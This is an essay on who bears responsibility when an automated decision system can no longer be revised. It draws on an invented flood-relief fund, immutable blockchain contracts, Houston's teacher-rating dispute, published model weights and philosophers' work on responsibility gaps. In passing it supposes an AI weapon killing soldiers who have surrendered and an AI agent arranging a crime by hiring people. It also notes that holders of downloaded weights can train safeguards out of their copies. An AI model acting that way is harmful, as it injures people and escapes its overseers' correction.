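# Responsibility for automated decision systems that no one has the power to revise

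## What revision power is and what responsibility requires

An automated decision system is one or more computer programs that settle questions officials or clerks would otherwise settle, such as whether an applicant gets a loan, a household qualifies for a benefit, or a driver owes a fine. Most such systems have an owner who can rewrite the rules or hand the work back to people. Others keep making decisions even though their designers, the organisations that deployed them and the people who use them have all lost the power to change those decisions, or never had it. When such a system does harm, philosophers and lawyers disagree about who is responsible. Some say no one is, some hold responsible the people who gave up control, and others argue that a person can be responsible without having any control. Some also think that giving up control is sometimes the right thing to do. Much of the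 disagreement depends on what "control" and "responsible" mean, and a small invented case helps clarify both words.

### A relief fund and four powers

Suppose a charity puts ten million dollars into a relief fund for a river valley, and a program pays the claims. A household gets $2,000 if the gauge at the town bridge reads above four metres on the day of the claim, and nothing otherwise. The program runs on a network of computers with many unrelated owners, so the charity can't stop it by switching off a machine. The founders worry that a future director will steal the money, or that a mayor will pressure the staff to favour supporters. They therefore destroy the administrator key, the only credential that lets anyone alter the program, in the week of the launch.

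For two years the fund works well. Then a dam fails on a tributary that joins the river below the bridge. Three hundred houses flood while the gauge reads 2.1 metres, and the program refuses every claim. The next spring, building work narrows the channel under the bridge, the gauge rises to 4.2 metres without a flood, and households on the hill, whose cellars are dry, collect $2,000 each. Everyone in the valley can see what is wrong with the rule.

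In everyday use, "control" covers at least four powers that matter here. The first is the power to make a decision, which the program exercises when it grants or refuses a claim. The second is the power to override, which means reversing or blocking a single decision without changing the system or its rules. A caseworker with this power could pay one of the flooded families, but would then have to do the same 299 more times. The third is the power to stop the system, which would have kept the money from the households on the hill but would not have paid any of the flooded families. The fourth is the power to revise the system, either by changing the rule, such as by adding a second gauge, or by changing who decides, such as by sending disputed claims to a panel of residents. The *allocation of decision powers* is the arrangement that determines which decisions a system makes and which are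 left to people. *Revision power* is the ability and authority to change that allocation, or the rules by which the system decides.

Revision power requires both the ability to change a system and the authority to do so. A burglar who found a flaw in the program might be able to alter it but would have no right to. A judge who ordered the charity to add a second gauge would have the authority but not the ability, so the order would not move any money.

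Stopping is the hardest of the four to classify. If a stop returned the money to the charity, and its staff then paid claims by hand, it would amount to a revision, because the staff would now be making the decisions. If it merely froze the money for ever, it would not be a revision, because nobody would have gained a say in anything. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a proposal about AI agents that act inside their users' online accounts, relies on much the same distinction. It argues that users should be able to end the agent's authority without closing the account, and that delegation begins to resemble a transfer of the account when they have no effective way to revoke that authority. By that test, the founders of the relief fund gave away the paying of claims rather than delegating it.

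Different people can hold the four powers in ordinary offices too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes public agencies that have automated student loans, social benefits and speeding tickets. The officials who meet citizens have little opportunity to question or change a decision, while managers and computer experts decide how to turn law and policy into code. Those officials may lack even an override, but others in the agency still have revision power, whereas no one has it over the relief fund.

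The philosopher James Moor argued in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that a computer could be a decision maker even though people use it to make decisions. This may seem odd for a program that only compares two numbers, and a common objection is that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do so. Moor replied that the objection confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them, which involves being in the appropriate situation and having the authority. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. The public uses the president to make decisions, and the president is still a decision maker. Moor concluded that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control."

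A system can have a lot of ability and little power, or the reverse. One of Moor's examples is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on drugs for hospital patients with bacterial infections. It used more than 200 rules, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. MYCIN had a fair amount of ability, but it only gave advice, and the physician kept the power to decide. The relief fund has almost no ability and complete power over ten million dollars. Moor's distinction also allows for a higher-level power, the power to decide who holds power. Voters have this power over the presidency and use it every four years, and the relief fund's founders had it over the fund until they destroyed the key.

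### Strict, divided and practical cases

The relief fund is a *strict case*, meaning that no party or group of parties acting together can revise it. Even if the founders, the current director, the mayor and every household in the valley agreed to use a second gauge, the program would go on using the first.

In a variant of the story, the founders cut the key into five pieces instead of destroying it, and give one to each of five trustees. The program accepts a change only when all five pieces are combined. This is a *divided case*, in which several parties could revise the system together but none can do so alone. After the dam fails, each trustee can truthfully say "I could not have fixed it", although the five together could have. If one trustee dies and nobody finds her piece, the other four pieces are useless and the case becomes strict, though no one chose this. If any three pieces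 were enough, the power to revise would survive the loss of two, and no single trustee could block a correction by refusing to take part.

In another version, the director keeps the whole key in the office safe, and the charity's statutes give her full authority to use it. But the contractor that wrote the program has gone out of business, nobody on the staff can read the code, and the only quote for a safe change exceeds the charity's yearly income. This is a *practical case*, in which someone has the formal authority to revise the system but cannot do so because they lack the knowledge, access or money.

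In 1997, the economists Aghion and Tirole drew a related distinction between formal and real authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a study of AI systems that support managers' decisions, uses their point that decision rights on paper are not the same as control in practice, because real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep the formal sign-off. The study also finds that the standard theories of delegation share the premise that the organisation ultimately sets its own decision boundaries and can revise them.

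None of the three versions of the fund satisfies that premise, though the practical case comes closest. A grant or a volunteer programmer could restore the director's power next week, but neither could restore a destroyed key. "She could not change it" is therefore a weaker excuse in the practical case, because its strength depends on what the change would have cost and how hard she looked for the money. If the quoted price had been $500, few people would accept that she was unable to act, and there is no obvious figure between $500 and the charity's whole income at which the excuse becomes a good one.

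### What "responsible" can mean

"Responsible" is no tidier a word than "control". Davis (2010), in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, an article on the professional responsibility of engineers, distinguished at least nine related senses. Kuflik, in *Computers in control* (1999), asked how far people should transfer responsibility to computers and managed with six. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists them by name, and in the relief fund they come out roughly like this:

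- *Causal responsibility* is being a cause of something. A storm is responsible for flooding, in Davis's example, and the program is responsible for the three hundred refusals. No blame follows from that alone.
- *Functional role responsibility* is having a job within a working whole. The gauge is responsible for measuring the river.
- *Moral accountability* belongs to agents who can give reasons for what they do, and whom others may fairly ask for those reasons and praise or blame. The founders are such agents. The program is not.
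- The *honorific* sense is praise of someone's character, as when people call the charity's treasurer a responsible person.
- *Role responsibility* consists of the duties that come with a post. The treasurer must keep the books, whether or not she deserves the compliment.
- *Oversight responsibility* is the duty to check whether a delegate still deserves its authority, and to withdraw the authority if it does not.

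A program can clearly be responsible in the causal and functional senses, and someone might give it the tasks of a job, such as a claims officer's. But this does not make it accountable. A slide from a 1979 IBM presentation read, in part, "a computer can never be held accountable", and Moor wrote in the same year that computers are causally responsible for their decisions but not legally or morally responsible. Kuflik asked how much functional or role responsibility people could responsibly hand to a computer without reserving oversight for themselves, and concluded that they must keep oversight.

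Oversight in this sense does not require anyone to check each decision. The older encyclopedia entry reports that Kuflik distinguished case-by-case override from periodic review and used relationships such as that between doctor and patient as a guide to balancing them. A patient who defers to a doctor need not question every prescription, but should be ready to reconsider relying on that doctor. Similarly, the charity could leave every claim to the program and still meet its oversight responsibility, provided it reviewed the program's record occasionally and could take the job away from the program.

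Legal philosophy adds answerability and liability. To be *answerable* for something is to owe others an explanation and justification of it. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the example of a driver who tells you that he drove into your parked car. You should not blame him straight away, but you can expect him to explain, and you can criticise him if he walks off with a shrug. If he swerved to avoid a small boy, he is still answerable for the damage, but he has a good answer. If he swerved to avoid a snail, his answer is bad and you may blame him. A driver whom an unforeseeable fit had left unconscious, however, can deny that the collision was his action at all.

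The article calls the stage after answerability "liability". At this stage, a person who lacks a good answer is open to blame or, in a criminal court, to conviction. Lawyers also use the word more widely, calling a party *liable* whenever the law obliges it to pay for a harm or suffer a penalty, with or without fault. So the founders may be answerable for the three hundred refusals (why only one gauge, and why destroy the key?) but deserve no blame because their answers are good, and a statute could still make them pay. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, saw a risk in treating liability as the whole of responsibility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her view, people who seek to establish liability look for someone to blame and to pay, and may excuse everyone else once they have found that person, whereas accountability applies to all who had a part in the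 outcome.

### The conditions for blame

Blame requires more than answerability does. Philosophers usually name two conditions for it, that the person had enough control over the action and that she knew enough about what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes these conditions as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* gives two cases in which a visitor walking down your hall causes your Ming vase to break but is not to blame. In the first, a child runs into her and sends her stumbling, so she lacks control. In the second, someone has just put the vase behind a door that she opens, so she lacks knowledge that nobody could have expected her to have.

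The law sometimes holds people responsible even when these conditions are not met. The article cites an English offence of being "found drunk in any highway". A person is guilty of it even if police officers carried him there. The article calls that result unjust, unless his own voluntary drinking led them to carry him out.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person must know to be blamed. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. His ignorance seems to excuse him, but most philosophers think it would not if it was his own fault, for instance because he had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread. Some think that to be blamed he must have believed this particular kind of injury could result, while others think it is enough that he expected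 someone to be harmed. The founders of the relief fund did not foresee a dam failure on a tributary, but they almost certainly saw that a rule with one gauge would go wrong some day. On the looser standard, that may be all the knowledge blame requires.

Automated systems can defeat both conditions. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, Trystan Goetze explains that no one controls a decision if a system makes it without any person's approval, and no one has the knowledge if the decision can't be predicted. The result is a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible although no one meets the conditions. Unpredictable machine-learning systems are the natural example, but the relief fund's program is predictable. Once the dam has failed, the director knows which families the program will refuse,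 and why. She meets the knowledge condition about as fully as anyone could, but she has no control over the refusals. Better explanations and more transparent code would therefore not solve the problem raised by a system that no one can revise.

Control can be interpreted in different ways. One standard reading defines it as the ability to do otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged that reading in 1969 with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* retells. Jones is considering an action that Black wants him to perform. Black would force him to if he wavered, but Jones acts on his own and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics doubt that the case rules out every alternative. Even if it does, Frankfurt's argument loosens the control condition for people who do something unavoidable, and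 it does not obviously extend to people who, like the director, can only watch. Jones acts for his own reasons, while the director does nothing when the program refuses a claim.

The difficulty is sharpest for oversight responsibility, which combines reviewing a delegate with withdrawing its authority when it fails. Destroying the key made only the withdrawal impossible. Anyone in the valley can still review the program by counting the refusals, comparing them with a map of the flood, and publishing the list. Moor held that people have "a continuing responsibility" to ask how competent a computer is at the decisions it makes, and why it is better to use the computer than a person. Both questions have clear answers for the fund: the program is bad at telling who has been flooded, and a panel of residents would do better. An ordinary organisation would then take the job away from the program,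 but here no one can. If oversight responsibility includes the duty to withdraw a failing delegate's authority, it is unclear who can bear it.

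## How a deployed system comes to have no one who can revise it

The founders of the relief fund gave up the power to revise it in a single, deliberate act. Owners of real systems sometimes do the same, nearly always on a blockchain. Other owners never had full power to revise their systems because a supplier kept part of it. Still others lost it when copies of the system spread or when the people who understood it left. How an owner lost the power largely determines whether anyone can get it back.

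### Giving up the key to a blockchain program

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain without a central authority. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, the record can hold programs as well as payments. Programmers call these programs smart contracts, though many are not legal contracts. According to *Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide on the Ethereum project's website, a developer writes the code, compiles it into a form that the network's computers can run, and sends it to the network in a transaction, for a fee. The program then has an address where it can hold money, and anyone can use it by sending a transaction to that address. By default, nobody can delete the program or reverse what it has done.

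The guide's example is a program that works as a cupcake vending machine. When deployed, it stores the developer's address as the "owner" and sets its stock to 100 cupcakes. Anyone can buy them for at least one ether each (ether is Ethereum's currency), but only the owner can refill the machine. Ownership here is only a line of code that compares the sender's address with the stored one. The administrator key is the secret number that lets the owner send transactions from that address.

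An owner can do only what the code allows. The cupcake program's owner can restock it, but she can't lower the price below one ether or withdraw the buyers' money, because the program has no function for either. It is a teaching example, but the same omissions in a real program would be permanent.

So a key lets its holder revise a system only if the developer has included something the key can change. *Upgrading smart contracts*, another guide on the same site, explains several ways to do this. A popular one splits the system into two programs. The first, called a proxy, receives every request and holds the money and the records. It also stores the address of the second program, which contains the rules, and runs the code at that address. To change the rules, an administrator deploys a third program and replaces the address stored in the proxy with the new program's address. Users then get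 different decisions, although nobody has altered any existing program. If the relief fund had worked this way, its administrator could have deployed a rule that used two gauges after the dam failed and pointed the proxy to it. The ten million dollars would have stayed in the proxy, and families would have kept applying at the same address.

Several people can share the power to overwrite that address. Some projects give it to a "multisig", an account whose transactions require signatures from a set number of key-holders, and others put each change to a vote. Both arrangements are divided cases, like the version of the relief fund with five trustees. Many projects also add a timelock, a compulsory delay before an approved change takes effect, so that users who dislike the change can leave first. The timelock also delays urgent repairs.

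The owner of a smart contract can give up the power to revise it in a single transaction. OpenZeppelin, a company that publishes ready-made code for smart contracts, provides a function called "renounceOwnership", which replaces the owner's address with an empty one for which nobody has a key. OpenZeppelin's *Access Control* warns that nobody can then use any function reserved for the owner. It also describes this as a common step once a project's early, centrally managed stage is over. The developers of Tornado Cash, a program that obscures where cryptocurrency came from, gave up their administrative access in 2020. If the owner's powers were the only way to change the rules, the result is an *immutable contract*, a program on a blockchain whose code no one can alter or remove, and therefore a strict case of a system that no one can revise.

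Renouncing ownership is easier to verify than destroying a key, which is what the founders of the relief fund did. A renunciation appears in the public record, but no one can prove that every copy of a key is gone. Outsiders still have to check every power, because a program may have more than one kind of administrator. According to *SoK of RWA Tokenization* (2026), a survey of blockchain tokens that represent real-world assets, such programs often contain dozens of separate roles, including one for creating tokens and another for pausing the system. A developer who renounces one role may therefore change very little if a colleague keeps another.

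Owners usually give up the power to revise a system to gain users' trust. ConsenSys Diligence's *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019) uses the example of an investment offer from someone who might run away with the money. If the offer is a program that can't change, a stranger can read the code and accept without trusting whoever wrote it. Keeping the power is also a security risk, because someone could steal the key that controls upgrades. In *The Dark Side of Upgrades*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) collected 37 security incidents connected with upgrades, with total losses of more than $400 million. In 14 of them, someone had used an upgrade to insert malicious code. Some owners can't give up the power, even if doing so would be safer. *SoK of RWA Tokenization* argues that tokens for real-world assets must stay changeable because the law changes, for example when the US government adds names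 to its sanctions list.

The number of programs that no one can revise is hard to estimate. Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson (2024), in *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design*, examined 44 million Ethereum contracts created up to mid-2023 and classed 3% of them, about 1.3 million, as upgradeable proxies. They found upgrades in only 4,397 of those, or 0.34%. The other 97% can't all be counted as strict cases, because the study left out some methods of upgrading, such as moving everything to a new contract, and a program without a proxy may still have an owner with real powers. Most contracts also decide little or nothing because they are barely used. About 90% had recorded a single transaction, typically the one that created them.

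Wang and colleagues found that a higher share, about 10% of 830,387 upgradeable contracts on Ethereum and a second blockchain, had been upgraded. But they counted only contracts that had already run code from more than one other program, so their sample probably over-represents contracts with active owners. On either count, most owners who keep the power to upgrade have never used it.

The lending system Liquity is a strict case, and its developers later found a fault in it. Users deposit cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow BOLD, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. According to the documentation published with Liquity's code, a borrower can be liquidated when the collateral falls below a minimum percentage of the debt. If the minimum is 110%, someone who owes 9,000 BOLD can be liquidated once the collateral is worth less than $9,900. In a liquidation, the program uses the collateral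 to settle the debt, whatever the borrower's reasons or prospects. Other users can deposit BOLD in a "Stability Pool", which pays off liquidated borrowers' debts and receives their collateral in return.

Liquity's *V2 Redeployment Updates* (2025) logs the team's response to a flaw in the Stability Pool of the system's second version. The team learned of the possible flaw on 12 February 2025 and advised depositors to withdraw their money that day. It confirmed the flaw a day later, when it knew of no affected users. By 18 February it was warning that people could lose any funds left in the pool, and was advising borrowers to close their loans. The team developed a fix but could not apply it to the running program because it had no administrative role over it. It had to deploy the corrected code as a separate program, which it did on 19 May, and invite users to move. Before deployment, more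 than 800 researchers searched the new code for faults in a five-week contest. The team accepted this delay because the new version is immutable too.

Liquity's users were better off than the flooded families in the valley because they could withdraw their money. Being able to leave gives nobody the power to revise the system, but it reduces the harm to people who hear the warning in time. Things outside the program could also affect its decisions, even though the developers could not change it. Liquity gets its prices from an external data service, and a wrong price could trigger a liquidation without any change to the rule, just as building work under the bridge changed whom the relief fund paid. Liquity also remains impossible to revise only as long as the Ethereum network runs programs as written. Ethereum's users refused to let it do so in 2016, after a theft from an investment fund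 called The DAO.

### Raskin's strong and weak contracts

*The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (Raskin, 2017) classifies smart contracts, or automated agreements, by the cost of revoking or modifying them. A smart contract is *weak* if a court could alter it fairly easily once it is running, and *strong* if the cost would be so high that it would make no sense for a court to try. Raskin's example of a weak contract is a transfer between two large financial institutions, which a judge could order them to undo. With a strong contract, courts are "helpless ex post", meaning that they can do nothing once it has started.

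Few agreements are strong in every part. Raskin imagined a contract for mowing a lawn, with a sensor that measures the grass and controls the payment. The payment is automatic, but the mowing depends on a person, and a court can excuse that person from doing it. To make the mowing self-enforcing too, Raskin had to imagine a device in the person's brain that caused crippling pain until he mowed the lawn. Raskin conceded that technology and society were far from pure strong contracts. Liquity doesn't have this difficulty because its terms only require moving tokens from one address to another.

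Raskin's line depends on cost, which is a matter of degree, so it differs from the line between strict and practical cases. The relief fund with a destroyed key would count as strong. The version with the unaffordable repair is only a practical case, but it would probably count as strong too, since a sensible judge would hesitate to order the repair.

"Helpless" is also a little too strong. A court that can't alter a program may still have power over the people who gained from it. A judge who couldn't stop the fund from paying the dry households on the hill might order them to return the money. The families below the dam would be harder to help this way, because the money they needed would still be inside the program.

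### A supplier's formula and a school district's dismissals

An organisation can end up with no one able to revise a system even when the software is ordinary and every part has a known owner. From 2011 to 2015 the Houston Independent School District in Texas rated many of its teachers partly by a score that a private company, SAS, calculated from their students' test results. The software, EVAAS, compared the students' progress on standardised tests with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The result was then divided by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and teachers were sorted into five bands, with figures below −2 in the lowest.

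In 2012 the district made low scores grounds for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a target of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The Houston Federation of Teachers sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, when neither the teachers nor the district could see how SAS calculated the scores (Education Week, 2017).

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes the arrangement. SAS treated its code as a trade secret and withheld it even from the school district, its customer. The district did not check the scores or hire anyone to check them. The teachers' expert failed to reproduce the results, despite having seen far more of the code than any teacher could. The district accepted that mistakes could happen, but it would not promptly correct even a known one. When teachers asked why, it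 replied in writing that SAS could only rerun the analysis for the entire district, that the district would have to pay for it again, and that the new run might change every other teacher's report.

When scores are relative, correcting one teacher's data can change another teacher's score. Suppose five teachers' classes improve by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points. The average is 6, so the third teacher is exactly average. If someone then finds that the first class really improved by 7 points, the average rises to 7 and the third teacher falls below it, though her own data has not changed. The real calculation was far more complicated, and one class would hardly move a statewide average. But the district used scores with two decimal places, and a teacher at −2.01 fell into a different band from a teacher at −1.99. The court wrote of the system's "house-of-cards fragility" and reasoned that no teacher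 could verify her own score without the data behind everyone else's. In Houston, overriding even a single score was therefore expensive and risked changing other teachers' results.

On 4 May 2017 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith allowed one of the teachers' claims to go ahead, that the district had denied them procedural due process, the constitutional right to a fair hearing before a public body takes away something such as a job under contract. He relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not retest the samples, which no longer existed. An appeal court had found their hearings unfair. Houston's teachers were in much the same position, since they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

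The judge dismissed the other claims, including the argument that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for firing teachers. On this reading, the Constitution lets governments use imprecise tools. The judge left the due process claim for trial without finally deciding whether the district had acted unlawfully, and the parties settled that October before a trial was held. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the teachers' side, the district agreed not to fire teachers on the basis of value-added scores that they can't independently test or challenge.

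In Houston, control over the system was only partly divided. SAS could change the formula, which the district could neither see nor change, but had no say in whom the district dismissed. Correcting a wrong score required both, because the district had to order and pay for the analysis and SAS had to run it. But the district alone decided how much the scores counted. It cut the weight of student performance from 50% of a teacher's appraisal to 30% for 2014–15, and it told the court that it had ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

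Smith made the same point about remedies. If secret algorithms are incompatible with due process, a court can overturn the policy of relying on them and leave the trade secrets alone. This changes how decision powers are allocated without requiring access to the code. The district was therefore unable to correct the score only as long as it chose to keep using scores of that kind. School districts in Tennessee had less freedom because the state had made a related SAS method mandatory, though the state could still have withdrawn that requirement.

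In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) studied what happens to employees lower down in an organisation when it introduces software to support its decisions. Managers choose the system, developers build it, other staff fit it into the daily work, and caseworkers apply the results. It may then be unclear who is responsible for a particular decision, and they call this a "responsibility vacuum". They also argue that employees who lack the authority to make the necessary changes to a system cannot bear ultimate responsibility for its decisions.

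An organisation uses their prototype tool, VERA, to record who may halt the system, who may change how people use it, and who may correct its data. "Nobody" is a permitted answer. The tool then flags anyone who has responsibility without the matching authority. It would probably flag Houston's principals, since the district assessed them partly on whether enough low-scoring teachers had left, although they had no control over the scores. The pandemic disrupted the plan to try the tool in case studies, so nobody knows how well it finds such mismatches in practice.

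### Copies that the developer cannot recall

Some developers of AI models publish the weights, the long list of numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who downloads the file and has a suitable computer can run the model without the developer's help. The developer can later remove the file from its website but can't delete the copies on other people's machines. Weights can also become public without the developer's consent. In March 2023, someone put the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered only to approved researchers, on a file-sharing network about a week after the company announced it.

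A developer may keep some legal authority over the copies through a licence that forbids certain uses. But it cannot change them itself, just as the judge who orders the charity to add a second gauge cannot install it.

This can look like the situation of Liquity's team, who also had to publish a corrected version and hope that people would adopt it. The people on the receiving end are in a very different position, though. Suppose that a housing association downloads a model and uses it to rank applicants for flats, and the developer then discovers that the model marks down anyone who has moved house often. The association can install the corrected version. It can also train its own copy further on better examples, send doubtful applications to a member of staff, or delete the model altogether. It has full revision power over its own system without the developer's consent, and the developer's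 helplessness is no excuse for the association. (The same freedom allows another holder to train the safeguards out of its copy.)

Anyone can copy a blockchain program's public code, but this does not offer the same freedom, because the copy does not include the money and records at the original address. Several teams had copied Liquity's second version, and some of them kept their copies changeable so that they could apply the fix directly. A resident of the valley could deploy a better relief fund in an afternoon, with two gauges and a panel of residents for disputed claims, but it would have no money to pay out. People depend on an immutable contract because of what that one running program holds. With published weights there is no shared original to depend on, and each copy affects only the people its holder uses it on.

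Whether publishing a model's weights creates a system that no one can revise depends on which system is meant. The housing association can revise its own ranking system. If nobody there knows how to retrain a model, retraining is out of reach in practice, but the association can still stop using the system. All the copies in the world, taken together, are closer to a case of divided power, because their holders could correct every copy if they all acted, but no single holder, nor the developer, could do it alone. The holders are much harder to coordinate than five trustees who each have a piece of a key. The trustees know one another and need only one meeting, while the holders of a popular model may number in the thousands and have no list of who they are. However, a holder who acts alone still protects everyone affected by her own copy, whereas a trustee who acts alone achieves nothing.

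### Lost keys and lost knowledge

A system can also lose its revisers by accident, which produces a strict case as surely as deliberate renunciation does. OpenZeppelin warns of several ways this can happen on a blockchain. An owner may transfer control to a mistyped address that nobody can use, so the library offers a version of the transfer that takes effect only when the new owner accepts. A project may also make a timelock its own administrator, so that every later change, including appointing new key-holders, has to go through the existing ones. If those people become unavailable, the timelock and everything it controls stay locked indefinitely.

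An error in the code can also leave a system with no one able to revise it. Yam was a financial project whose users governed it by voting with tokens. On 12 August 2020, its team found a bug that would create far more tokens than intended and send the surplus to the project's own reserve. The Block's *YAM token's market cap collapses by more than 90% within minutes* reports that the surplus made it impossible to reach the quorum, the minimum number of tokens that had to take part for a vote to be valid.

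Suppose a change needs votes from half of all tokens and there are 100 tokens, so 50 votes are enough. If the program then creates 900 more tokens that nobody can vote with, a change needs 500 votes, but only 100 can be cast. Yam's users had shared the power to revise the system, as in any divided case, and the error took that power from all of them at once. About $750,000 was stuck in the project's treasury. Users of the Parity wallet had similarly lost access to their money in 2017, when a stranger disabled code that their wallets shared. Brock Elmore, one of Yam's creators, apologised publicly and wrote that he had failed, accepting blame for a system he could no longer repair.

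Some accidents destroy the system along with the power to revise it. Wang and colleagues counted 47 upgrades in which an administrator had pointed a contract to an empty address, which leaves it unable to function. Any money in the contract may be out of reach, but the contract no longer makes decisions. The strict cases that keep working cause the most trouble for a theory of responsibility.

Ordinary software seldom reaches the point where no one can revise it. When the maker of a program closes down, or the last employee who understood it retires, the owner usually still has the machine and the authority to change what runs on it. In April 2020, as unemployment claims soared in the pandemic, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, publicly appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's benefits system still depended on it. New Jersey came close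 to having a system that no one could revise in practice, because it had every right to change the system but too few people who could do so safely. It could also hardly switch the system off while so many residents were waiting for payments.

Secrecy makes this kind of loss worse. If SAS had gone out of business while Houston was still using its scores, even expert programmers could not have repaired the formula for the district, because the district had never had a copy. The district could still have stopped using the scores and judged its teachers by other means. A practical case allows such substitutes, as well as hiring, retraining and rebuilding.

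## The view that no one is responsible

The director of the relief fund knows that the program will refuse the same families after the next dam failure, and she can do nothing about it. One could conclude that nobody is responsible for the refusals. The philosophers who developed this view mostly wanted to avoid blaming people for things they could not control, though the view can sound like an excuse. One of them used it to argue that armies should not use certain weapons at all.

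### Matthias on the loss of control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the familiar idea that blame requires control. A machine's maker passes control to the user by describing in the operating manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, since everyone knows how candles behave. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

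Matthias argued that sometimes no one is responsible for the harm a machine causes. He imagined a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the technician loses the vehicle in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. He then gave the vehicle software that learns from the ground it has already crossed. If it now drives into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the software acted on what it had learned on Mars. In another example, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this. Matthias thought society had to choose between giving up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, and facing a growing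 class of harms for which it could not justly hold anyone responsible.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies the same reasoning to AI agents that hire people through online platforms. If an agent given a lawful goal arranges a crime, its developer and user may both have been unable to predict the crime, and the people it hired may not have known that they were taking part in one.

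Matthias did not think ordinary programs raised this problem. When a programmer has written every line, he held, errors can "always be identified, isolated and fixed", and the programmer is responsible for them. In the relief fund, everyone has identified the error and any programmer could point to the line containing it, but nobody can fix it. So part of Matthias's reason for not worrying about ordinary programs fails when no one can revise them. The other part still holds because somebody chose the faulty rule, though nobody can be blamed for leaving it uncorrected once the key is gone.

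### Sparrow on weapons that no one can answer for

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an AI-controlled aircraft bombing a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft is working properly, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asked whom a court should try when the aircraft does it.

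The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, a machine that learns and makes its own choices will do things they neither predicted nor controlled, and Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and is responsible if they do. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow argued, the officer would be blamed for decisions she did not make. The machine itself could be responsible only if people could punish it, which would require it to suffer in a way that others found morally serious. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too young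 to be responsible for what they do.

Sparrow's other premise was that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argued that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and that an army that can't tell them treats its enemies "like vermin". He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Schulzke replied in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can solve the problem. His reply doesn't help much with the relief fund, because nobody in the charity can give the program an order.

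Sparrow's conclusion is attractive for systems that no one can revise, because it treats "no one is responsible" as a reason not to build them rather than as an excuse. But it applies to them imperfectly. The demand for someone to answer is stronger when people die than when they lose $2,000. Sparrow's examples also support different conclusions. He wrote that when an army uses anti-personnel mines, no one takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. He also held that if anyone is responsible for what a device with little or no autonomy does, it is the person who put it there. An artillery shell is a system that no one can revise for the perhaps half a minute it is in flight, and this does not excuse the officer who ordered the shot.

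The best reply is that half a minute is very different from thirty years. The officer can check what lies in the shell's path, but the founders of the relief fund made a rule for every future flood in the valley, including floods caused by dams not yet built. The longer a system runs after anyone could last change it, the less its decisions resemble anything a person chose.

### Matching responsibility to power

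Neither argument, as its author gave it, covers a program that only compares two numbers. A principle from engineering fits better. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, hold that people's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and that their authority should not exceed their ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Ability here includes information, tools and time as well as skill. A driver may have final authority over a car but little ability to control it if it has no steering wheel or warns her of danger only at the last second. Holding her fully responsible for a crash in such a car would make her a scapegoat.

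In a strict case, everyone's ability to change the system is zero, so their authority and responsibility should be zero too. This is the simplest argument that no one is responsible for such a system's decisions. It does not depend on learning, artificial intelligence or secret code, and it applies even to a system that follows a fixed rule using one gauge.

An understandable rule may even make matters worse for the people it affects. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that systems which explain their decisions can falsely suggest that the people they decide about have some control, and so share the responsibility. In the valley, someone might tell a flooded family that they had always known about the gauge and should have bought insurance, even though knowing about it gave them no power over the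 program.

The principle has two weaknesses as an argument for the no-one view. First, it is advice about design, and a designer who finds that a person's responsibility exceeds their ability can either reduce the responsibility or increase the ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to have more ability. In a strict case, only reducing the responsibility is possible, because somebody removed the ability. Second, the principle does not specify the time at which it applies. The founders had complete ability and authority in the week of the launch, so it would have allowed them complete responsibility then.

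### Who could have prevented the outcome

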